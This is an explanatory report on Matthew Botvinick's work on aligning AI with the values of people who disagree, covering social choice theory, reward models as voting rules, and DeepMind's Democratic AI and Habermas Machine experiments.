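# Matthew Botvinick on aligning AI with collective human values

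## Who Botvinick is, and why aligning AI with many people is hard

Matthew Botvinick is a cognitive neuroscientist and AI researcher who leads work on AI and the rule of law at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since 2022 he has published, mostly with colleagues, on how an AI system could serve people whose values conflict. According to the Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*, he completed his undergraduate degree at Stanford in 1989, medical school at Cornell in 1994, and a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. He is also board-certified in psychiatry, according to *Matthew Botvinick*, a biography on the website of the civic-education organisation iCivics. He taught at the University of Pennsylvania until 2007 and then at Princeton, which he left in 2016 for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

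Botvinick directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and later became Senior Director of Research and Senior Technology and Policy Advisor there. According to an earlier version of his iCivics biography, he was also a Resident Fellow at Yale Law School while in that post, and he is now a Senior Fellow there. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his move to Anthropic on 11 March 2026. Anthropic's announcement named him as a founding hire of the Anthropic Institute, a unit that studies what powerful AI will do to society. Princeton University Press published his book on AI and democracy, *AI and Political Freedom*, in October 2026. Google therefore employed him when he and his colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on AI systems trained on the votes and ratings of people who disagree, and Anthropic, a competitor of Google, employed him when the book came out. Both companies sell AI models and stand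 to gain if the public believes that such models can respect what a divided public wants. That is a good reason to look at how the experiments worked before accepting their conclusions.

### Obedience, and whose values

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with people's intentions or values. Part of the difficulty is getting a system to follow instructions as the speaker meant them. If a hospital manager asks an AI system to shorten the waiting list and it deletes names, it has failed at that. Another difficulty is that people want different things. The surgeons may want the longest-waiting patients treated first, while the accident department wants the sickest treated first. A system that could carry out either policy flawlessly would still need a way to decide whom to obey, and agreement on whom to obey would not make a badly built system comply. The two problems need separate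 solutions, and a company can make great progress on the first while settling the second by default, in favour of whoever writes the instructions.

Anthropic's announcement lists among the Institute's concerns how society will "help companies determine" the appropriate values for AI systems, wording that leaves the decision to the companies.

Botvinick described the problem in July 2020 on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#106* (2020), when he was DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. He said that making the world better presumably means making life better for humans, which requires studying what humans want. He then asked "what if two humans want different things" and a single AI agent has to satisfy both. He thought that answering this question requires engineers to go beyond engineering into economics, politics and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules and other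 ways of aggregating preferences. He doubted that it was AI engineers' place to build in their own answer. He said that only a small group of people can make these systems, but everyone has to discuss what counts as a better world, and he wanted to know how to make such choices democratically.

Botvinick called the fear of losing control of AI hugely important, and he did not expect AI systems to turn out benevolent unless people set things up with great care. He also said that people want help with some things and want to do others themselves, so a machine that did everything for them would not be doing what they wanted. By then, part of his team had started reading economics and political theory. He said they were trying to find small experiments rather than write philosophy papers. Two years later, in *Realizing the promise of AI* (2022), an article he wrote alone, he asked how best to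 develop AI to maximise its benefits to humanity, which he called "a new calling for cognitive science" in the subtitle. He did not propose in these remarks or the article whose values should prevail.

### How training on ratings becomes a vote

The standard way of aligning a language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, already contains an answer to this problem, though few of the developers who use it chose that answer deliberately. Developers cannot write down every behaviour they want, so they pay annotators to read a prompt and two possible responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to predict, as a score, how much a person will like a given output. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

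Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(y) is the score of response y and r(z) the score of response z, the formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers y:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being picked, and a wider gap makes the choice of the higher-scoring one more certain. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. The formula uses a single scoring function, r, for everybody. This is statistically sound if the annotators share one standard and sometimes make mistakes, because the mistakes average out. If they disagree because their values differ, the same calculation becomes preference aggregation, which combines several people's preferences into one collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment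 in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of aggregation. They want developers to say openly who judges, by what criteria, and how the judgments are combined.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. The Borda rule, named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, rates each option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. At the best-fitting scores, the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals the response's actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so sorting by score gives the same order as sorting by actual win rate. This holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score.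 Real training has neither, so it only approximates Borda.

Many developers change the rule by first taking a majority vote on each pair of options and discarding the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on those labels yields the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. To an engineer, this step looks like cleaning up noisy data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences defines a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone intended it to.

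Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable against most alternatives over those that some love and others hate, which can be described as favouring compromise or blandness. The resulting score does not show how much people disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between reward models' scores for two responses was similar whether or not the pair had split the annotators, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A language model trained on such scores is encouraged about as much to be decisive on contested matters as on settled ones.

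### Nine voters and three responses

Suppose nine annotators rank three responses to the same prompt.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Six of the nine annotators prefer response A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. Although each annotator's ranking is consistent, the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever response the developers pick, a majority would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

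No reward model can express this cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. Suppose each pair comes up equally often. A wins 6 of 9 votes against B and 4 of 9 against C, an average of 5/9. B wins 3 of 9 against A and 7 of 9 against C, which also averages 5/9. C averages 7/18. The fitted model therefore gives A and B the same score and C a lower one. It predicts an even split between A and B, although the real split was six to three, and it predicts that A beats C about 61% of the time, although a majority prefers C.

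If the developers first reduce each pair to its majority winner, every response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same score. Instant runoff, which some countries use in elections, would eliminate C for having the fewest first places, pass its two votes to A, and declare A the winner by six to three. The annotators' opinions are the same under each method. Conitzer and colleagues give a starker case with 23 voters, in which Borda ranks C first, instant runoff ranks A first, and a method called ranked pairs, which sets aside the narrowest majority in a cycle, ranks B first.

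### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to hope that some cleverer rule avoids all this. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that none does, if the rule has to meet a certain set of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five, for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might hold.
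- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others think.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how people order x and y, and not on what they think of some third option.

With two or more people and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five. Pairwise majority voting fails the second, as the nine annotators' rankings show. Borda fails the last, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so A and B tie at 10. If the three annotators who like B best move C from second place to last, A rises to 13 and B stays at 10, although nobody has changed their mind about A against B. Annotators who knew how their rankings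 would be pooled could exploit this. Three whose honest ranking is B, A, C could turn B's defeat into a tie by pretending to like A least.

The theorem rules out a neutral way of deriving "what the group prefers" from rankings alone. Anyone who trains one model on many people's rankings has given up at least one of the conditions, and it is fair to ask which. Many usable rules remain, each with a known defect, and some defects are much easier to live with than others. So the theorem does not support the conclusion of some political theorists, following William Riker, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax independence and let opinions about third options count.

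People's preferences are seldom as scattered as the first condition allows, which offers another way out. If everyone can place the options on a common line, such as from left to right or from cheap to expensive, and likes them less the further they lie from a personal favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people never cycles, and the middle voter's favourite wins. In 1992 the political theorist David Miller suggested that deliberation, in which people discuss and weigh reasons and other views before they decide, can bring preferences into this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later evidence that it sometimes does. If so, talking before voting can remove the cycle as well as inform the voters.

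Arrow also assumed that the rule could use only rankings. If people grade the options instead, and mean roughly the same thing by "good" and "poor", the impossibility disappears, because ordering options by their median grade meets all five conditions, suitably restated. Numerical ratings carry even more information. They can be combined using a social welfare function, which here means a formula that turns everyone's ratings of an option into one score for the group. (Arrow used the term for his rules on rankings.) The formula might add up the ratings or use only the rating of the least satisfied person. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that numerical ratings avoid the impossibility only if they are comparable between people, so that one person's 7 stands for as much satisfaction as another's. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. A research team that averages ratings avoids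 the theorem by assuming that he was wrong, at least for its own participants and scale.

### Whose claim a joint paper makes

Most of the evidence on Botvinick's views comes from papers with many authors. In the 2020 interview, he interrupted his summary of two of these papers to ask that his co-authors get credit, and said he was embarrassed to act as spokesperson for work that owed so much to them. This report therefore uses "Botvinick argues" or "Botvinick said" only for what he wrote alone or said himself. It attributes claims in joint papers to him and his co-authors together, because his name on a paper doesn't show that a particular idea or sentence was his. Views inferred from the design of an experiment are labeled as inferences. For example, a team that trains a reward model on pooled comparisons has used something close to the Borda rule, but it would be a guess to say that anyone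 on the team thinks Borda is the fairest way to settle a disagreement.

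## 2022: AI systems trained on the votes and ratings of people who disagree

In July 2022, Botvinick and ten colleagues, all but one of them at DeepMind, published *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022). In the experiment, they trained an AI system to divide money among people who started with different amounts, and judged it by whether those people voted for its way of dividing the money. They called the method Democratic AI.

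### The investment game

Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round, one of them, the "head" player, receives ten coins, and the three "tail" players each receive two, four, six, eight or ten coins, with the same amount for all three depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule that the players know only as a "referee" divides it among the four. If the rule is an equal split, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so each player does best by keeping everything and taking a share of what the others put in, but if they all do that, nobody gets the extra 60%.

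The researchers took three rival rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, on the principle that they answer for their choices but not for their starting wealth. Suppose the head player puts in five of ten coins and each tail player puts in both of two. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

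| Rule | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player pays in five coins and gets half of them back. As expected, in a first experiment with 756 players, tail players learned to contribute more under this rule but head players did not, and head players gave less when the others were poorer. A rule that is too hard on the rich player can therefore lose votes, because that player contributes less and the fund shrinks for everyone.

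### Training a rule to win votes

Training against live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the team built simulated ones. It took records from about 4,000 pilot participants and trained neural networks to predict a person's next contribution from the game so far. The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of people's votes was their payout relative to their endowment. The team therefore added up each simulated player's relative payouts under the two rules, R(A) and R(B), and set the chance of a vote for A at

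P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R(A) − R(B))))

Another network divided the fund into four shares, based on the four endowments and the current round's contributions. Over 10,000 updates, the training program simulated batches of games, calculated the network's expected votes in a contest with the liberal egalitarian rule, and adjusted the network to win more votes. The researchers chose that rule as the opponent because it had beaten every other rule in a simulated tournament across a continuous family of rules that included all three rivals.

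So most of the votes that shaped the rule came from a formula in which people's votes depend only on their own relative payout. Human votes came later, as a test of the rule and as data for another round of training.

The learned rule is closest to the liberal egalitarian one, since it rewards contributions relative to endowment. But it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment, which Koster and colleagues interpret as a penalty on free riders. They deliberately gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, so it can't penalize players for what they did in those rounds, and a two-dimensional chart can describe the whole rule.

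New players then spent ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money. The trained rule won 513 of 776 votes (66.2%) against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against the libertarian rule and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues report a sample of 2,508 for these contests, which looks like an error because the votes add up to 3,260 and their total of 4,776 participants over three experiments implies 3,284.

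The last of those results is less impressive than the average suggests. With equal endowments, the trained rule won 64.5% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, which came from existing philosophy. With the most unequal endowments, it won 47.4%, which is statistically a draw.

The team also compared the trained rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the trained rule. The human referees had tended to give poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

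If three of the four players voted for a rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing under it. Every vote therefore shifted the odds equally, and nobody could gain by voting insincerely. Because there were only two rules to choose from, the voting cycles behind Arrow's theorem could not arise.

### What protects the minority

Three of every four voters were tail players, so a system trained to win votes might favor them at the fourth player's expense. Koster and colleagues raise this objection themselves, calling it the "tyranny of the majority". They argue that the problem is less acute in their game, where the rich player is in the minority, as the rich are in most real distributions of income. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, similar to those in law. In DeepMind's announcement of the paper, they wrote that more work was needed on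 how to trade off the preferences of majorities and minorities.

One of their experiments addresses this more directly than their answer does. They trained a second rule on simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid out mainly to the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, the whole group earned less, and 57.2% of 736 participants preferred the original rule. The majority needed the head player's coins, which protected that player from the worst treatment. A minority with nothing the majority needs would not have this protection, and the experiment included no such minority.

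Koster and colleagues also write that their results do not support "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. They present Democratic AI as a research method for finding policies that people might like, and would leave elected representatives to put any policy into effect. In the review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), Botvinick and several of the same colleagues later placed the method within the wider field of using machine learning to design auctions, taxes and other social rules.

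In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) objected to the word "democratic" despite this disclaimer. They saw the experiment as experimental economics with machine learning added, and argued that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and argument. Their best point is that people may change their preferences when they deliberate, but a method that measures preferences and adds them up does not allow for this. The players in the investment game could learn from experience how each rule affected them, but they had no way to persuade one another.

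### Writing a statement for a divided group

The second paper, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, November 2022), deals with opinions rather than coins. It describes a system that writes a group statement, a short text meant to express what the group's members can jointly endorse. Botvinick is again one of eleven authors. The list of contributions names him and four others for conceptualisation, and other people for the experiments, the training and the method of choosing a statement, so the details below are poor evidence of his personal views.

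The system works in five steps:

1. Each member of a group of four or five people writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?"
2. A language model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, receives the question and the opinions and generates 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model takes one person's opinion and one candidate at a time, and predicts how far that person would agree with the candidate.
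4. A social welfare function combines the predictions for each candidate into one score for the group.
5. The members see the highest-scoring candidate and rate it from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

Step 3 departs from standard practice because its reward model gives a candidate a different score for each opinion. Disagreement therefore remains until step 4, where the designers have to choose how to resolve it.

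Training and testing involved 3,211 people in the UK, divided into 746 groups. The team fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. It did not select for agreement, because it wanted candidate statements that took a range of positions. It also threw out the ratings of anyone whose two ratings of the same statement differed too much, which removed 31% of participants from the test data. This is a sensible precaution against careless clicking, but it means that a group's measured "preferences" are those of its more consistent members.

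The researchers compared the full system with Chinchilla given only instructions, with Chinchilla given instructions and three examples, and with the fine-tuned model without steps 3 and 4. Groups preferred the full system's statements to those of the two prompted models more than 70% of the time. Its advantage over the fine-tuned model alone was much smaller but statistically reliable, so selecting statements by predicted agreement helped. On questions that had initially split the group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement in 40.8% of cases, compared with 32% to 34% for the other three.

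Participants also rated the system's statements against the opinions of others in their group. They preferred their favourite of three generated statements to their favourite human opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on topics absent from the training data. This is a weak comparison between the system and people, because the people had written their own views without being asked to look for common ground.

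Participants could rate a statement highly because anyone would agree with it, whatever the group had written. To check for this, the team generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants. Those whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated their quality about the same. The opinions therefore affected the statements, but the effect was modest, and much of the statements' appeal seems to have come from something else.

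Two of the published examples illustrate the output better than the averages do. One group considered whether to ban smoking in the home. Three members opposed a ban and one wanted smoking banned everywhere. The selected statement was that a ban was acceptable in public places but not in the home, and the members rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. The other group considered whether the government should subsidise house prices. The selected statement had a new opening sentence that began "We believe", followed by one member's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about "a handout to the idle". Another member had rejected subsidies altogether.

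Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous and misrepresent the minority. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which cites their paper as an inspiration, avoids this problem by producing several statements instead of one, each representing an equal share of the population. With five statements on abortion policy, 84 of 100 US residents said the one assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A government could use these statements to learn what its citizens think, but not what they could agree to do.

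### The sum and the worst-off person

For step 4, Bakker and colleagues used a family of social welfare functions with one adjustable number, α, which sets how much inequality counts against an option. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' scores,

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, the formula gives the average score, which ranks options the same way as the sum. The researchers call this utilitarian. At α = 1, where the formula has to be replaced by its limit, options rank by the product of their scores. As α grows, low scores weigh more, until only the lowest matters. The researchers call this extreme Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by the position of the worst-off.

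Suppose three people rate two statements.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Statement B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The utilitarian function ranks A higher, while the Rawlsian function ranks B higher. B also has the higher product, 64 to 36. B ranks higher at any α above about 0.37, so a fairly mild aversion to inequality is enough to reverse the utilitarian ranking.

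If the third person rates B at 7 instead of 4, B's total rises to 15 and B wins, although nobody else has changed their mind. The third person may be exaggerating to get their way, may really feel that strongly, or may use the ends of a scale where others stay near the middle. The rating is 7 in each case, and adding it to other people's ratings assumes that ratings are comparable between people, which Arrow rejected.

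The original ratings also depend on that assumption. Choosing A over B gives the first two people two more points each and the third person three fewer. The total gain of four outweighs the loss of three only if each of the third person's points is worth less than four-thirds of one of the others' points, which no rating form can establish. Bakker and colleagues say they assume comparable preferences "for simplicity".

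This exaggeration does not change the Rawlsian function's choice, because B's lowest rating stays at 4. But if the first person pretends to hate B and rates it 1, the two statements tie.

The way Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model partly protected the system from inflated ratings. They converted the ratings into pairs, recorded only which statement each person had rated higher, and discarded pairs less than two points apart. Whether the third person gave B a 4 or a 7, the record would have been the same, "B over A". But because every pair compares two statements for a single person, adding a constant to all the scores for one person's opinion would fit the data equally well. A sum would still rank the statements the same way, since the constant raises them all equally. The Rawlsian function, however, has to identify who is worst off, which these comparisons alone cannot determine.

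The paper's mathematics allows a choice between theories of fairness, but when the team tested three welfare functions on real groups, they did not detect the differences they expected. Statements selected by the Rawlsian function did not leave the least satisfied member happier. The only reliable difference was in the opposite direction, with the utilitarian selections doing better by the Rawlsian standard. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest ratings, which left little for the other functions to improve. Uncertainty in comparing different people's scores may also have contributed.

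### The price of preventing exaggeration

Later theory suggests that exaggeration is a serious danger. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single dishonest rater can make the outcome of one welfare-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, which shifts the whole result in that rater's favour. A method that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off rater can also be manipulated.

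They also proved that if no rater can ever gain by lying, a method for k raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare. This follows from an old result about voting, which says that a method that guarantees honest reporting must either obey one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. (Koster and colleagues' ballot was a choice between two options.) Under extra assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues get close to both honest reporting and the best total welfare by taking medians of what they learn about each rater. Medians would also keep the result the same in the example above, where A's median is 6 and B's is 4 whether the third person rates B 4 or 7. However, they do this by ignoring how unhappy the third person is with A.

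Another remedy is to ask people only which response they prefer, not how strongly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when raters can misstate which response they prefer but not the strength of that preference, standard training comes close to a separate vote on each issue, in which nobody can gain by answering falsely. Botvinick and his colleagues switched to rankings in their 2024 system.

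Strength of preference also carries information, however. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a simple proof using two models, one better at medical questions and the other at recipes. Two users may agree on every comparison of answers and still want different models, because one cares more about medicine. Since their comparisons are identical, no method that uses only comparisons can serve both. Halpern and colleagues note a related problem, that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. A welfare function that favours broad approval needs that distinction. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover it, so full ratings are not the only alternative to single votes.

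### Groups with nothing at stake

The 2022 experiments establish that developers can train a system towards the verdict of a particular group, and that members of new groups notice the difference. This was an advance for a field that mostly trained models to please one imaginary average user. The conditions were favourable, though. Bakker and colleagues' participants had no reason to exaggerate, since no decision followed from the statement and their pay did not depend on it. About half of the groups' questions had produced no disagreement about the basic proposal. The groups had at most five members, all from one country, who never spoke to each other. Koster and colleagues' players had money at stake, but only a few pounds. They also learned about each rule by living under it for ten rounds, which citizens can rarely do with a tax system before they vote on it.

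## 2024: the Habermas Machine and the objections from social choice theory

In October 2024, Botvinick and eleven colleagues described a successor to the 2022 statement-writing system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024), published in *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The main changes from 2022 are that group members can criticise a draft and get a revision, and that an election using rankings replaces the formula that added up ratings. The paper lists Botvinick under conceptualisation, supervision and writing, so it is better evidence of his views than the 2022 paper, although its claims are still joint ones.

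### From opinions to a final vote

A group, usually of five people, takes about 15 minutes over each question. The process begins much as it did in 2022:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank them.
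4. The Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked votes, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and a second Schulze count picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts new candidates using the opinions, the critiques and the first winning statement, and the members rank the revised statements.
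7. The members choose between the first winning statement and the winning revision.

The members never talk to each other. Professional mediators sometimes work like this too, meeting each party in private before proposing a text.

### The Schulze count

The Schulze method compares every pair of options. An option that beats all the others head to head wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method rates each chain of victories by its narrowest victory. X finishes ahead of Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

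The nine annotators whose rankings formed a cycle preferred A to B by 6–3, B to C by 7–2 and C to A by 5–4. The count goes as follows:

| Pair | Strongest chain for the first | Strongest chain for the second | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 6 | B beats C, C beats A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 7 | C beats A, A beats B: 5 | B |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 6 | C beats A: 5 | A |

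A wins. If the language model had never drafted B, which lost, C would have beaten A 5–4. If the model had left out A instead, B would have beaten C 7–2. Any of the three statements can win, depending on which ones are on the ballot, even though nobody changes their mind and the votes are counted honestly each time. Arrow's theorem leads us to expect this failure of independence from a rule of this kind.

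The model that writes the candidate statements therefore has some power over the result. This is true even without a cycle, because a statement that every member would have ranked first cannot win if the model never drafts it. Members can ask for something different in their critiques, but they cannot add their own statements to the ballot.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, a property called independence of clones. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group choosing a restaurant. If 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one, but someone lists its two floors as separate options, each floor may get 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Sixteen drafts from one language model are likely to include many near-copies, so the choice was sensible, though the method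 can't make up for statements the model failed to draft.

### What happened in the groups

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited on a crowdsourcing site. To compare the machine with people, the team formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The mediators were amateurs, and this test had no critique round. The machine's statements were also longer (about 126 words, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length.

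Another 155 people, who rated the statements as outsiders, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no statistical difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest result in the body of the paper is that the machine's statements looked less like the writer's own opinion.

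In three further cohorts totaling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply valued a text more after working on it, the team had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revisions, some of which the machine had written without seeing the critiques. These participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

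The groups also became less divided. The team measured agreement as the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points and an even split 0. This score rose by about eight points on average, and in the first cohort the proportion of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so mediation seems to have reduced division in a way that exposure to other views alone did not. The mediator may not have needed to be an AI, though, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

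To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and critiques raised the weight of their opinions from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones. This is a rough measure, since a text's place on the scale accounted for only 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own position. The process as a whole, however, drew people towards the majority, perhaps contrary to what the minority expected. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

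The team repeated the procedure with 200 people in the UK. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, had recruited them to match the national population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony usual at a citizens' assembly. Division fell by a similar amount. On five of nine questions, the researchers found some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, for example, while views on Brexit did not move. They found no link between the political lean of the machine's statements and the direction people moved, although a small effect would be easy to miss with only one assembly.

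The team tested the system by removing parts of it in turn. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper that Botvinick co-wrote and the team first presented at a workshop in April 2025, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed a statement. Most of the machine's success therefore came from choosing well among drafts, so it is important to know how it chooses and which drafts it has to choose from.

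### Fairness in counting, predicting and drafting

In the follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues look for unfairness at each stage of the simulated election. The 2022 welfare functions for aggregating ratings relied on the assumption that ratings are comparable between people. Tessler and colleagues now call that assumption "questionable" and add that such functions may reward exaggeration. They also say designers could change the counting rule to give minorities more influence.

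Prediction is a less familiar source of unfairness. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences over statements instead of asking for them. If the reward model predicts some members' rankings badly, those members have less influence, even though the count gives every ranking equal weight. Tessler and colleagues expect this to affect people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes. This seems to be the best of their proposals, because participants would then have a direct say in the rankings counted as their votes.

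They acknowledge that the 2024 system had no way to ensure that its draft statements were diverse or representative, and only avoided proposing the same statement twice. Ideally, they write, the drafts together would mirror the spread of opinion in the group. They do not yet have a good way to measure this, because a successful compromise often contains an idea that no participant had expressed.

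They also hope to reach much larger groups by working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and then among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. But counting in stages can let a minority prevail. If a bare majority decided every stage, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents, could decide for the whole assembly.

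Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere. If they misrepresent their opinions, the statement may not reflect the real common ground, and people who use the system repeatedly may learn how to manipulate it. Among the nine annotators, for example, the three who rank B first, C second and A last get their worst result when A wins. If they pretend to prefer C to B, C beats both rivals 5–4 and they get their second choice. They could submit this false ranking directly in the members' own vote on the finalists. In the simulated election, they would have to write an opinion that led the reward model to predict it, which is harder. The experiments gave participants little reason to misreport their opinions. Tessler and colleagues call for adversarial testing and for research into what rational misreporting would look like.

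### How far the machine meets the demands of social choice theory

One of Conitzer and colleagues' demands is that developers combine people's judgments in an open way. The Habermas Machine meets this demand much better than ordinary training on human ratings does. It keeps each person's predicted preferences separate until a named rule combines them, gives the same result if two people swap rankings, and handles clones (near-identical options). It is also close to a proposal by Conitzer and colleagues in which a system answers a prompt by generating many responses, simulating an election among them and returning the winner. They cite the 2022 statement-writing system as a precedent.

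The machine does less well on the choice of who gives feedback. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to come from the people a system will affect, or from a representative selection of them, but the reward model learned from a convenience sample with too few people over 65. Only the 200-person assembly was representative. The Schulze method is also open to strategic voting, like every reasonable voting rule.

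The social choice theorists Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. They note that the extra weight minorities received in the 2024 experiments was an average, which guarantees nothing to any particular group. They also object to the method's independence of clones. Suppose the machine drafts 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, because the 99 neutral drafts count as one.

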